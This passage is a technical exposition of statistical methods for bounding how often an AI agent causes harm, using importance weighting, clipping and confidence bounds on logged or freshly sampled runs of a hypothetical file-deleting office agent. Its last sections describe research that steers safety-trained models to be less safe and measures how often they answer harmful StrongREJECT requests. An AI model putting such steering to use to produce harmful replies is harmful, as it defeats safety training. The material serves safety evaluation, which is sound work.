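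This result doesn't apply to importance weights, because they average 1. In the example, V can't exceed a million, since the new policy can't take an action with probability above 1. That cap alone limits the harm rate to 1, but counting safe outcomes can give a tighter limit. A lower limit on the average weighted safe outcome, w·(1 − h), is easy to get, and subtracting it from 1 gives an upper limit on the harm rate.

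A known upper bound on the variance would also be enough, and *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) builds confidence limits from one. An evaluator can compute this bound from the two policies, because the variance of a weighted harm label is at most the average squared weight. For the office agent the bound is 2.14, more than ten times the true variance of 0.2, so the confidence limits would be much wider than necessary.

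Gabbianelli and colleagues conclude that two-sided confidence limits are a poor choice for importance-weighted estimates of positive rewards. With implicit exploration, the probability that the estimate exceeds the true value by more than log(1/δ)/(2γn) is at most δ, however large the weights. The margin for underestimation has an extra term that depends on the unknown rewards. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) also notes that two-sided limits can be loose because they treat both tails alike.

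### A lower limit from capped rewards

Thomas and colleagues used the capping argument to get a lower limit on a new policy's reward. Let Y be a run's weighted reward after capping at c, with average Ȳ and sample variance V over n logged runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average reward is at least

Ȳ − √(2V·log(2/δ)/n) − 7c·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The square-root term is the usual allowance for sampling error. The last term covers large values that may be absent from the log, and it is proportional to the threshold c. The bound is the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil applied to the capped values, with c as the known maximum that the inequality requires.

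Their 100,000 simulated runs, mentioned earlier, came from mountain car, a standard control problem, and had up to 20 steps each. A run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so the largest possible weighted reward was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The largest one in the log was only about 316. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191, and four methods gave these 95% lower limits:

| Method | Lower limit | What widens the limit |
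|---|---|---|
| Capped (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.154 | The chosen threshold |
| Anderson | 0.055 | The largest value in the log |
| Empirical Bernstein, uncapped | −129,703 | The largest possible value, divided by n |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | The largest possible value, divided by √n |

The true average reward lies between 0 and 1, so the two negative limits add no information. The best threshold for the capped method was about 100, well below the largest value in the log. Anderson's method requires all runs to come from the same logging policy, but the capped method can combine logs from several policies and give each its own threshold. This suits developers whose logs come from several versions of an agent.

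A second test suggests how much data rare outcomes need. Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on records from a large company's website, where users clicked on about 0.4% of the advertisements. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per 20-step run and the new one 0.086. The lower limit for the new policy was 0.077 with two million logged runs, just enough to show an improvement, and 0.0803 with five million.

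To get an upper limit on harm, the evaluator applies the formula to weighted safe outcomes and subtracts the result from 1. With the office agent's true averages and variances, a threshold of 5 and 10,000 records, the limit is 0.025. It remains valid even if the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions, as Thomas and colleagues prove for rewards.

### Choosing the threshold for the office agent

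An upper bound can be valid but too loose to be useful. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of costs between −1 and 0, for which zero is always a valid upper bound. Similarly, 1 is always a valid upper bound on a harm rate, but it is uninformative. The evaluator therefore wants the lowest valid bound.

The limit of 0.025 for the office agent is higher than it needs to be because it estimates the missing mass from the log. An evaluator who calculates the missing mass m from the two policies' action probabilities only needs to allow for sampling error in the clipped harm. Clipped harm labels lie between 0 and M, so the same inequality gives the upper bound

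average clipped harm + m + √(2V·log(2/δ)/n) + 7M·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is now the sample variance of the clipped harm labels. At 95% confidence, log(2/δ) is about 3.69. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, use this inequality in a similar way for implicit exploration weights.

The table shows the four parts of the bound for the office agent, again with the true averages and variances inserted.

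| Records | Threshold M | Clipped harm | Missing mass | Variance allowance | Range allowance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0095 | 0.0009 | 0.0043 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0090 | 0.0014 | 0.0086 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0861 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0090 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0096 |
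| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 | 0.0043 |

With 10,000 records, a threshold of M = 5 gives the lowest bound. Raising M from 5 to 10 recovers 0.0005 of missing mass but adds 0.0043 to the range allowance. Lowering M below 5 would clip the edits as well, and at M = 1 the missing mass would be about 0.05.

With a million records, the allowances are very small and the missing mass matters most, so the best threshold is 100, which clips nothing. The bound is then 0.0043, about twice the true harm rate. At a threshold of 5, the bound could never fall below 0.0098, however many records the log holds. The two thresholds give equal bounds at about 170,000 records.

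A threshold chosen to make an estimate accurate can be a poor choice for a bound. Ionides recommends a threshold equal to the square root of n, which is 100 for 10,000 records and gives a bound nearly seven times as high as the bound from a threshold of 5. The threshold that minimizes the mean squared error is 17, which gives a bound of 0.026.

The evaluator can also fix an acceptable harm rate and calculate the confidence level at which the data show that the true rate is below it, as Thomas and colleagues do for rewards. With a million records and no clipping, the confidence that the office agent's harm rate is below 0.005 is about 99.3%.

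### Fixing the threshold before seeing the data

The 95% guarantee applies only if the threshold is chosen without looking at the records used for the bound. An evaluator who tries many thresholds and reports the lowest bound can end up with one that is low by chance. For example, a log may happen to contain several harmless deletions and no harmful ones. High thresholds then look best, because they remove the missing mass without raising the clipped harm estimate. But that estimate is too low, because the harmful deletions are missing from the log by chance.

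Thomas and colleagues deal with this by splitting the log. They use one twentieth of it to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the limit. For each candidate threshold, they use the small part's average and variance to predict the limit that the large part would give. They then choose the threshold with the best predicted limit. They call the scheme "ad hoc" and suggest that a better method would also decide how much data to set aside.

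Splitting the log raises the office agent's bound only slightly. At a threshold of 5, the bound is 0.0152 when computed from 9,500 records, compared with 0.0150 from all 10,000. However, the evaluator can learn almost nothing about deletions from the other 500 records, because 95% of samples that size don't contain any. A sample without deletions gives no reason to raise the threshold above 5. Keeping it at 5 happens to be right for this log, but the sample can't show how harmful deletions are.

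The evaluator can also list a few thresholds in advance and divide the permitted 5% error among them. With three thresholds, each bound must hold with about 98.3% confidence, and the evaluator may report the lowest. For the office agent this gives 0.0164, slightly worse than the bound from splitting the records, but the evaluator can use every record.

Bottou and colleagues used the fifth-largest weight in their data as the threshold, then computed the estimate from the same data. In general, the stated confidence no longer holds when the threshold is chosen this way. When the office agent's weights are clipped rather than trimmed, this rule sets the threshold at 5 in more than 99% of 10,000-record logs and at 100 in practically every million-record log, the best choice in the table for each log size. But the office agent has only three possible weights, so this result is little evidence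 of how the rule performs on logs whose weights vary continuously.

An evaluator who knows the action probabilities may be able to choose a good threshold without using any of the log. At a given threshold, the missing mass and the range allowance depend only on the two policies, the confidence level and the number of records. For the office agent with 10,000 records, their sum is 0.014 at a threshold of 5, 0.018 at 10 and 0.086 at 100. With a million records the order reverses, and 100 is again the best. The evaluator can compare thresholds on a separate sample of requests before reading any harm labels, and then use the whole log for the bound.

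### A bound for self-normalized estimates

Some methods need no threshold. Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a lower limit on reward from the self-normalized estimate. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for x of at least 2, the true average reward is at least

B·(self-normalized estimate − ε) − √(x/(2n)),

with any negative result replaced by zero. The term ε measures how much the estimate could change if single records were redrawn. B is a correction for bias between 0 and 1, and it gets smaller as the policies diverge. The evaluator can calculate both by simulating new sets of actions from the logging policy, without knowing the rewards of those actions. The square-root term allows for chance variation in the contexts.

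An evaluator would again want to apply this limit to safe outcomes, but the proof doesn't cover them. The original proof relied on an inequality that requires the total weighted reward to rise with the weights. According to a later correction, this may fail because a different action changes the reward as well as the weight. The repaired proof assumes that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. That is true when the task is to pick the correct label for an image, but the office agent can usually read, edit or delete a file without causing harm, so several actions would earn a 1.

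Even if the proof covered safe outcomes, the allowance for contexts would be too large for rare harm. At 95% confidence and 10,000 records, it is 0.0136, about six times the office agent's harm rate.

In the experiments, each context did have one correct action. On simulated logs of 10,000 records, the limit stayed below the true reward in all 100 repetitions. Kuzborskij and colleagues also tested a limit based on empirical likelihood, which is guaranteed to hold only as the log's size approaches infinity. It was very close to the true reward on average, but at high confidence levels it was wrong more often than those levels allow. A large-sample approximation can therefore fail even with 10,000 records when the weights are uneven.

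### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi and colleagues replaced the sharp cap with a logarithm. Their bound applies to costs between −1 and 0, and the adjusted cost of each record has to lie between the weighted cost and zero. To get an upper bound on harm, the evaluator sets the cost to h − 1 and computes

L = (1/n)·[Σ log(1 + λ·wᵢ·(1 − hᵢ)) − log(1/δ)],

and with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(π) ≤ 1 − (e^L − 1)/λ.

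The constant λ must be positive and fixed in advance. It acts like a soft threshold at 1/λ. When λ is 0.01, a safe edit with a weight of 5 counts as 4.9, and a safe deletion with a weight of 100 counts as 69. A weight of 10,000 would count as 462. As λ approaches zero, the smoothed weights return to the ordinary ones.

The proof of the bound uses the product of the factors 1 + λ·wᵢ·(1 − hᵢ) over all the records. The records are independent and each weighted safe outcome averages 1 − R(π), so the product has an expected value of (1 + λ(1 − R(π)))^n. Because the product is non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and solving for R(π) gives the bound. The proof doesn't require a maximum weight, because every factor is at least 1. If the log lacks some of the new policy's actions, the expected product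 is smaller, so the bound still holds.

Sakhi and colleagues reached the same formula through a family of bounds that use increasing numbers of moments (averages of powers) of the weighted outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best adjustment is ordinary clipping at 1/λ when the bound uses only the first two moments. When it uses all of them, the best choice is not to clip, and the logarithm limits the influence of large weights. They prove that this last bound is always at least as tight as the corresponding one for implicit exploration.

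They compared five bounds on kropt, a classification dataset they converted into logged decisions. The table gives the gap between each bound and the true cost, as a share of that cost.

| Bound | 256 records | 1,024 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized (Kuzborskij and colleagues) | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.257 |
| Clipping, empirical Bernstein | 0.917 | 0.554 | 0.138 |
| Clipping, two-moment bound | 0.364 | 0.240 | 0.049 |
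| Implicit exploration | 0.373 | 0.226 | 0.041 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.362 | 0.213 | 0.035 |

Logarithmic smoothing also gave the tightest bounds across about 500 combinations of policies, noise levels and 11 datasets. But a gap that is small relative to the success rate can be large relative to the rate of a rare harm. In the kropt test, the target policy chose the best label almost every time and succeeded about 80% of the time, so a gap of 3.5% is about 0.028 in absolute terms. That hardly matters when the policy fails about 20% of the time, but it is thirteen times the office agent's harm rate.

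The experiments set λ to 1/√n, which is not always a good choice for rare harm. For the office agent with 10,000 records, that gives λ = 0.01 and a bound of about 0.036, worse than the 0.025 from capped safe outcomes. Setting λ to 0.06 instead gives 0.017. With a million records, the default gives 0.0056 and the best value of λ gives 0.0044. (These figures use the expected value of the logarithms, so the bound on a particular log would vary.)

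Sakhi and colleagues note that the condition on costs doesn't hold for doubly robust estimates, so an evaluator can't simply combine logarithmic smoothing with an outcome model.

### Tuning on the same data

Zhu and Duchi showed that the evaluator can choose λ after seeing the log without weakening the guarantee. They test whether the average of a non-negative quantity is at most some stated value. To bound harm, let Y be the weighted safe outcome and let s be a proposed value for its average. For a fixed λ, the product

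Π (1 + λYᵢ)/(1 + λs)

has an expected value of at most 1 if the true average is at most s. By Markov's inequality, it then exceeds 20 with probability at most 5%. The evaluator rejects every value of s for which the product reaches 20, and the smallest value that remains is the lower limit on the safe rate. This is logarithmic smoothing in another form.

If the evaluator instead picks the λ that makes the product largest on the actual log, the product's expected value can exceed 1 and Markov's inequality no longer applies. In 2003, Wang and Zhao conjectured a formula that would make the test valid anyway. Zhu and Duchi proved it in 2026, as did Ming, Shen and Wang independently. Zhu and Duchi write the statistic in terms of a proportion t between 0 and 1, and setting t = λs/(1 + λs) gives the product above.

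With this result, an evaluator can get the office agent's bound of 0.017 from 10,000 records without splitting the log or guessing λ. In the simplest case, where the two policies are identical and 10,000 records contain no harm, the method correctly gives 0.0003, the standard limit for unweighted data.

The method also works with a fixed clipping threshold and a calculated missing mass. With M at 5, a clipped harm label is at most 5, so 5 minus the label is never negative. A lower limit on the average of that difference gives an upper limit on the clipped harm. For the office agent with 10,000 records, adding the missing mass to this upper limit gives a bound of about 0.012, compared with 0.015 from empirical Bernstein. At this threshold, knowing the clipped harm exactly would reduce the bound only to 0.0098. The evaluator must still choose M without using the harm labels, because the new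 proof covers only the choice of λ.

Zhu and Duchi also extended the exact binomial test, the standard method for yes-or-no data, to any non-negative quantity. They proved that the evaluator can run both tests and keep the stronger result without correcting for having run two. In their simulations, the new tests detected false claims substantially more often than empirical Bernstein and other established methods. For values in a known range, such as clipped harm labels, *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that a related interval by Gaffke becomes as narrow as the usual normal-approximation interval in large samples.

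### Logs that keep growing

All the bounds so far assume that the evaluator decides in advance when to stop collecting records. But an evaluator may compute a bound every week and release the new agent as soon as the bound falls below some limit. Each weekly bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* solves this with confidence sequences, which are series of limits that all hold at once with the stated probability. The evaluator can look at the data at any time and stop for any reason. The logging policy may also change in response to earlier records, as long as the evaluator knows its probabilities at each step. For independent records with finite variance, the limits narrow at the rate √(log log n / n), only slightly slower than ordinary confidence limits.

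The method doesn't need to know the largest weight either. In the paper's example, a trial assigns a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group. Most treated patients therefore have a weight of 5, and a few have a weight of 1,000. Limits that depend on the largest possible weight are much wider than limits based on the variance in the data. An evaluator may still want to examine the high-risk group separately, since a log with few treated patients from that group provides little information about their outcomes.

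*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) adapts logarithmic smoothing to developers who repeatedly release a policy, collect new records and update the policy. Its bound holds simultaneously for all releases and uses the records from all the earlier policies. The paper also derives a bound on the difference between a new policy's cost and the average cost of the policies that produced the log. With the cost set to h − 1, this limits how much more harmful the new agent is than its predecessors were on average. This second bound can be tighter than one on the harm rate itself when the new policy is almost deterministic and closely resembles the old ones. The experiments measured how well the trained policies performed rather than how tight the bounds were, so they don't show how much tighter the second bound would be for rare harm.

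## Long outputs and multi-step agents

So far, each record has been a single action, but a chatbot's reply can run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it did harm. The weight of such a record is the product of the ratios for each token or step. Clipping still makes the harm estimate too low, and adding the missing mass still gives an upper bound. However, the missing mass grows with length, and for long outputs the bound approaches 1.

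### One ratio per step

Let xₜ be everything the agent has seen before step t, including its own earlier actions, and let aₜ be the action it takes. The ratio for that step and the weight of the whole record are

rₜ = π(aₜ|xₜ) / μ(aₜ|xₜ) and W = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T.

The probability of the record also depends on how the environment responded, for example with search results or a user's reply. Given the same history, those responses are equally likely under either policy, so their probabilities cancel in the importance weight. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language-model agents.

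Suppose each of the office agent's tasks now takes ten actions, with the same probabilities at every step. The largest possible weight rises from 100 to 100¹⁰, and the average squared weight from 2.14 to about 2,000.

The logarithm of W is a sum of T terms, so if the terms are independent and each has standard deviation σ, its standard deviation is σ√T. Zhang, Ye and colleagues measured the spread while training a 4-billion-parameter model and found that it closely followed the square root of the token's position (*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). When they kept each running product between 0.5 and 5, the limits affected almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones.

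Agents that interact with websites and simulated rooms produce far larger weights. On four benchmarks with average lengths of about 6 to 30 steps, Liu and colleagues compared logged policies with new ones that took half their actions at random. The log weights reached 18 to 35 in absolute value, and e³⁵ is about 10¹⁵. Plain importance sampling often ranked the new policies in nearly the reverse of their true order. Self-normalized estimates did better on average, but on the longest tasks a single run dominated the sum and the ranking was uninformative.

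### Three places to put the cap

An evaluator can cap the whole product W at M, or cap each ratio and then multiply. If the log shows which step did the harm, a third option is to weight the harm at step t by the product of the ratios so far,

ρₜ = r₁ × … × rₜ,

and cap that. Leaving out the later ratios causes no bias, because given the first t steps their product averages 1. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the terms of a training update, along with the result that ρₜ varies less than W. The label must be settled by step t, though. If the agent could restore a deleted file later, the later ratios matter too.

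All three methods make the harm estimate too low, for the same reason as with single actions. If no ratio is ever raised, the weight V that the evaluator uses is never above the true weight W. For a harm label h between 0 and 1,

0 ≤ E_μ[W·h] − E_μ[V·h] ≤ E_μ[W] − E_μ[V] = 1 − E_μ[V].

The left side shows that the estimate can't be too high on average, and the right side is the missing mass. As before, adding this mass to the estimate also covers harm from actions that the old policy never took. The same argument applies to the harm at each step, with ρₜ in place of W.

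The office agent's new policy causes 0.0219 harmful actions per ten-action task. The table gives the average estimate and the upper bound, before any allowance for sampling error.

| Method | Average estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the whole product at 10 | 0.00359 | 1.23 |
| Cap each ratio at 10, then multiply | 0.00363 | 0.87 |
| Weight each action by the ratios so far, capped at 10 | 0.00375 | 0.64 |

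Each estimate is about a sixth of the true harm. Capping each ratio gives much less protection against sampling error than capping the whole product, because the product of the capped ratios can still reach 10¹⁰.

Capping the product of the ratios through step t, ρₜ, always keeps at least as much harm as capping the whole product, W. Given the first t steps, the average of min(W, M) can't exceed M or the average of W, which is ρₜ, so it is at most min(ρₜ, M). The same reasoning shows that adding steps never reduces the missing mass.

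Many training systems use a fourth method, which weights each token by its own ratio and ignores the ratios of earlier tokens. For example, *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) caps each token's ratio at 2. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) points out that this method doesn't correct the distribution of the earlier text. It also makes the direction of the error in a harm estimate unpredictable, because ignoring the earlier ratios is the same as setting them to 1, which raises those below 1 and lowers those above 1.

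Suppose deletions do harm only when the agent has skipped a backup, and the old agent skipped it on half of its tasks. If the new agent skips it on 10%, the ratio the evaluator leaves out is 0.2, and the estimated harm from deletions is five times the true amount. If the new agent skips it on 90%, the omitted ratio is 1.8, and the estimate is 44% too low. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) finds that the bias from setting ratios to 1 in training grows with the gap between the policies.

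*EPIC* (2026) describes another training method, which uses the geometric mean of all the ratios. This also raises products below 1, so a harm estimate based on it could be too high or too low. These methods are meant to keep training stable, which doesn't require knowing the direction of the error.

### How the missing mass grows

The missing mass has a simple formula if log W is roughly normal. Let s = σ√T be the standard deviation of log W under the logging policy. If X is normal with mean a and variance s², the average of e^X is e^(a + s²/2). The weights average 1, so the mean of log W must be −s²/2.

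The missing mass splits into two terms:

E_μ[(W − M)⁺] = E_μ[W · 1{W > M}] − M · P_μ(W > M).

Weighting by W turns an average over the log into an average over the target policy, so the first term is P_π(W > M). For a normal distribution, this weighting moves the mean of log W up by s², from −s²/2 to s²/2, and leaves the variance unchanged. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the missing mass is

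m = Φ(s/2 − log M / s) − M · Φ(−s/2 − log M / s).

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) uses this formula with M = 2 for single tokens. For whole outputs with σ = 0.1 and M = 100, the formula gives the following values.

| Tokens | Standard deviation of log W | Median weight in the log | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
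| 100 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.000004 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.048 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.011 | 0.37 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.000004 | 0.91 |

A standard deviation of 0.1 means the two policies typically differ by about 10% in the probability they give a token. Clipping has almost no effect on the upper bound on the harm rate at 100 tokens, but at 2,500 tokens the bound can't be below 0.91, even if the log contains no harm. The unclipped estimate would probably be close to zero on the same log, because a typical output has a weight of 0.000004.

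The bound stops being useful once the missing mass exceeds the harm rate the evaluator will accept. In this example, the evaluator can use it to show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs only if the outputs are shorter than about 185 tokens. The formula depends on length and σ only through Tσ², so halving σ makes the bound work for outputs four times as long.

Raising the cap M helps only if log M grows roughly in proportion to output length. The missing mass becomes large when log M is close to Tσ²/2, the KL divergence between the two policies over the whole output. At 2,500 tokens, reducing the missing mass to 1% would require a cap of about 13 billion. The range allowance in the empirical Bernstein bound would then exceed 1 with fewer than about 110 billion logged records.

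Zhang and colleagues let the log of their cap grow with the square root of the token position, which kept the share of clipped tokens at about 5–10% throughout. The missing mass would still grow under that rule. Under the target policy, the average of log W rises in proportion to length, so it eventually exceeds the log of any cap that follows the rule.

Real ratios are often less regular than the formula assumes. When Li and colleagues compared a model in training with an outdated copy of itself, 1% of the tokens accounted for 78% of the total difference early in training. In a larger model, the effective sample size (the number of unweighted records that would give about the same precision) fell to half the number of tokens much sooner than a normal distribution predicts. The formula is therefore useful for planning, but the evaluator should estimate the missing mass from the actual weights.

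### What can shorten the product

Steps where both policies assign the same probability have a ratio of 1 and add nothing to the spread of the weights. If a new office agent uses the same language model to write text as the old one and differs only in the rule that picks its tools, the evaluator needs only the ratios for tool choices. Angell and colleagues shorten the product in freshly sampled data by having another model write the first tokens and the target model write the rest. In both cases the shorter product is exactly the true weight, so capping it still makes the harm estimate too low.

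The agreement has to be exact, because small differences add up over a long response. Li and colleagues ran the same model parameters in a low-precision number format and in the trainer's higher precision. The log probabilities differed by about 0.02 per token and by 8.9 in total on long responses. If the log importance weights of those responses were normal with a mean of −8.9, a cap of 100 would leave a missing mass of 0.78.

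An evaluator can also weight by the decision instead of its wording. For example, an agent can request the same deletion in many different sentences. If the wording affects neither the outcome nor any later step, the right ratio is the new policy's total probability of requesting that deletion, summed across all wordings, divided by the old policy's total. This averages out irrelevant variation before the cap applies, which can only reduce the missing mass. The estimate still errs on the low side.

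Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings is difficult. For reasoning models, Angell and colleagues consider a judge that reads only the final answer, but their weight still includes every token of the reasoning. To remove those tokens from the weight, the evaluator would need the total probability of reaching the answer through any chain of reasoning.

Deleting the ratios of tokens that look unimportant is riskier. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) found that ratios varied widely on formatting tokens, which mattered little to the agent's reasoning. Deleting these ratios would reduce the spread, but it has the same effect as setting them to 1, so it would raise every ratio below 1. The direction of the estimate's bias is known only if the deleted ratios would average 1 among records with the same remaining decisions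 and the same outcome. Formatting tokens may not meet that condition, since a badly formatted command can fail or do something unintended.

Marginalized weights replace the product with a single ratio for each situation the agent gets into:

w(s,a) = (how often the new policy reaches state s and takes action a) / (how often that pair appears in the log).

How often the agent ends up in each state now matters, but the number of earlier steps does not. In the office agent's ten-action tasks, earlier actions don't affect later requests, so these weights are the original 0.95, 5 and 100. Capping them at 10 gives an upper bound of 0.094 harmful actions per task, compared with 0.64 from the best of the three products.

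With exact marginalized weights, the direction of the clipping bias is still known if the state includes everything that affects how harmful an action is. For a language-model agent, the safest choice of state is the entire conversation. But each conversation can arise in only one way, so its marginalized weight is still the product ρₜ. Marginalizing therefore helps only if the evaluator summarizes the conversation, and a summary that leaves out whether the agent made a backup could make the estimate too high or too low.

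The evaluator also has to learn these weights from data, because no one knows how often the new policy would reach each state. Jiang and Huang note that methods of this kind are generally biased. Learned weights can be too high in some states and too low in others, so capping them doesn't guarantee a low estimate.

Their upper bound does extend to many steps. Let q(s,a) be a model's prediction of the total future harm after action a in state s, and let q(s,π) be its average over the new policy's actions. For any weights w, the upper bound is the largest value, over a list of such models, of

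q(s₀,π) + E_μ[w(s,a)·(h + γ·q(s′,π) − q(s,a))],

where s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later harm count slightly less. As with single actions, the bound holds if the true model is on the list. Jiang and Huang also derive a version that holds if a list of weight functions contains the true weights.

### Why the environment now matters

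For a single action, an evaluator can calculate the missing mass from a sample of requests and the two policies' probabilities. For a long reply with no interaction, the evaluator can have the new model write replies to logged requests and average (1 − M/W)⁺ over them. When there are several steps, the missing mass also depends on how the environment or user responds between steps, even though the probabilities of those responses cancel from each record's weight.

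Suppose both office agents always ask before deleting, and the user agrees with probability u. After a yes, the old agent deletes with probability 0.005 and the new one with probability 0.5. The weight of a deletion is 100, so capping at 10 removes 90% of the new agent's deletions from the estimate, and the missing mass is 0.45u. That is 0.009 if users agree 2% of the time and 0.225 if they agree half the time, even though the agents are the same. An evaluator who knows nothing about users can assume they always agree, but the missing mass is then 0.45.

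Because the log contains real responses, we can use it to estimate the missing mass without any model of the environment. The estimate is one minus the average capped weight. With M at 100 and 10,000 records, its standard error can be as large as 0.1. The capped safe-outcome bound already allows for this sampling error.

A simulated user or environment would give a more precise figure, but only for the simulated world. Replaying the logged responses to the new agent is a poor substitute, because its actions soon lead to situations that the log doesn't contain. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this by switching models partway through software-repair tasks and rebuilding the environment at that point. When the switch came 30% of the way through, only 3% of the later logged states still applied if a larger model took over, and 8% if a smaller one did. Some of this was noise, since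 restarting the same model also changed the course of many runs, but 27% and 74% of the later logged states still applied in that case.

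## Sampling from a less safe model instead of using logs

Instead of using logs from an older and usually safer policy, the evaluator can choose a model to generate new outputs if harm is recognizable from the output alone or the agent can run in a realistic sandbox. A model that does harm more often than the target can be a better choice than the target itself. Its harmful outputs get small weights, so clipping removes little or nothing. But the model may rarely produce some of the harms that the target does. Those harms still carry large weights, and most samples don't contain them.

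### Small weights on harmful outputs

The sampler is the model that generates the fresh outputs. It replaces the logging policy, so μ now denotes the sampler's probabilities and the weight is still π/μ. Suppose the evaluator samples from a less safe version of the office agent that deletes on 50% of requests, edits on 5% and reads on 45%. The target deletes on 1%, so a deletion now has a weight of 0.02, compared with 100 in the old log. Edits have a weight of 1 and reads a weight of 2.09.

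A sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about 1,000 harmful deletions, each with a very small weight. The standard error of the estimated harm rate is 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 for running the target directly and 0.0045 for the old log. Clipping at 10 changes nothing, because no weight is that large. Clipping at 1 keeps 98% of the true harm rate, compared with 6% for the old log.

### Harms that the sampler seldom produces

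Now suppose half of the target's deletions are of working files and half are of backups, and that both kinds cause harm 20% of the time. The reckless agent still deletes on half of all requests, but it deletes a backup only once in 100,000 requests. A backup deletion then has a weight of 500.

About 98% of 10,000-output samples contain no harmful backup deletion. The estimates from these samples average 0.0012, just over half the true rate of 0.0022. The standard error computed from such a sample is about 0.0002, but the true standard error is 0.0071, which is larger than the old log's. Checking the weights usually doesn't reveal the problem either, because 90% of samples contain no backup deletions at all. In those samples, the largest weight is 2.09 and the effective sample size is 4,900, which looks adequate.

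Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They warn that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", and that the effective sample size can stay high while the sampler misses a whole type of failure. They also split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (R²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

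where R is the target's harm rate and r is the sampler's. The first part depends only on how often the sampler does harm. In the second, χ² measures how far the mix of harms differs from the target's, and it is zero if the proportions are the same.

| Source of the outputs | Harm rate r | Scarcity, (1 − r)/r | Mismatch, χ²/r | Standard error, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old log | 0.00014 | 7,200 | 34,500 | 0.0045 |
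| Target itself | 0.0022 | 455 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Reckless agent, both kinds of deletion | 0.10 | 9 | 60 | 0.0002 |
| Reckless agent, almost only working files | 0.10 | 9 | 104,000 | 0.0071 |

The two reckless agents do harm equally often, so an evaluator can't tell a good sampler from a bad one by counting harmful outputs. The ideal sampler would produce only harmful outputs, with the same relative frequencies they have under the target, and its estimate would have no variance. But building it would require already knowing the harm rate.

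The evaluator can detect the gap from the missing mass. If the target writes 10,000 outputs, about 50 will be backup deletions, and the evaluator can see that each has a weight of 500 without labelling any outputs for harm. With the weights clipped at 10, the estimate averages 0.0012 and the missing mass is 0.0049. Their sum, 0.0061, is an upper bound that covers the true rate. This check is less informative for long replies, because harmless ones can also have huge weights. For example, if the sampler seldom refuses a request, every refusal has a large weight.

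### From single tokens to harmful replies

Research on this problem for language models started with a simpler event. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) compared methods for estimating how often a random input would make one particular token the model's top choice. They used models with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random input, and tokens whose probability of being the top choice was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and they checked the estimates against the results from 4.3 billion random inputs.

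The importance samplers searched for inputs that raised the token's score, then weighted the results. A second approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling. All the methods gave point estimates, many of which were zero.

Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation was worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when no search can find a triggering input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

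Angell and colleagues studied whole replies instead of single tokens, estimating how often the target model, sampling at random, would give a harmful answer to a fixed query. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When each model gave its single most likely reply, four of the five answered harmfully on at most 1.6% of the queries. With 10,000 random replies to each query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries, and Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, to 18%.

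For each target model, Angell and colleagues made a less safe variant by altering the model's internal activations. They used 10% of the queries to choose how strongly to alter them, then drew 1,000 weighted replies per query. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct replies, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Making the variant less safe did not always help, because stronger changes made harm more common but also made the replies less like the target's, which increased the variance.

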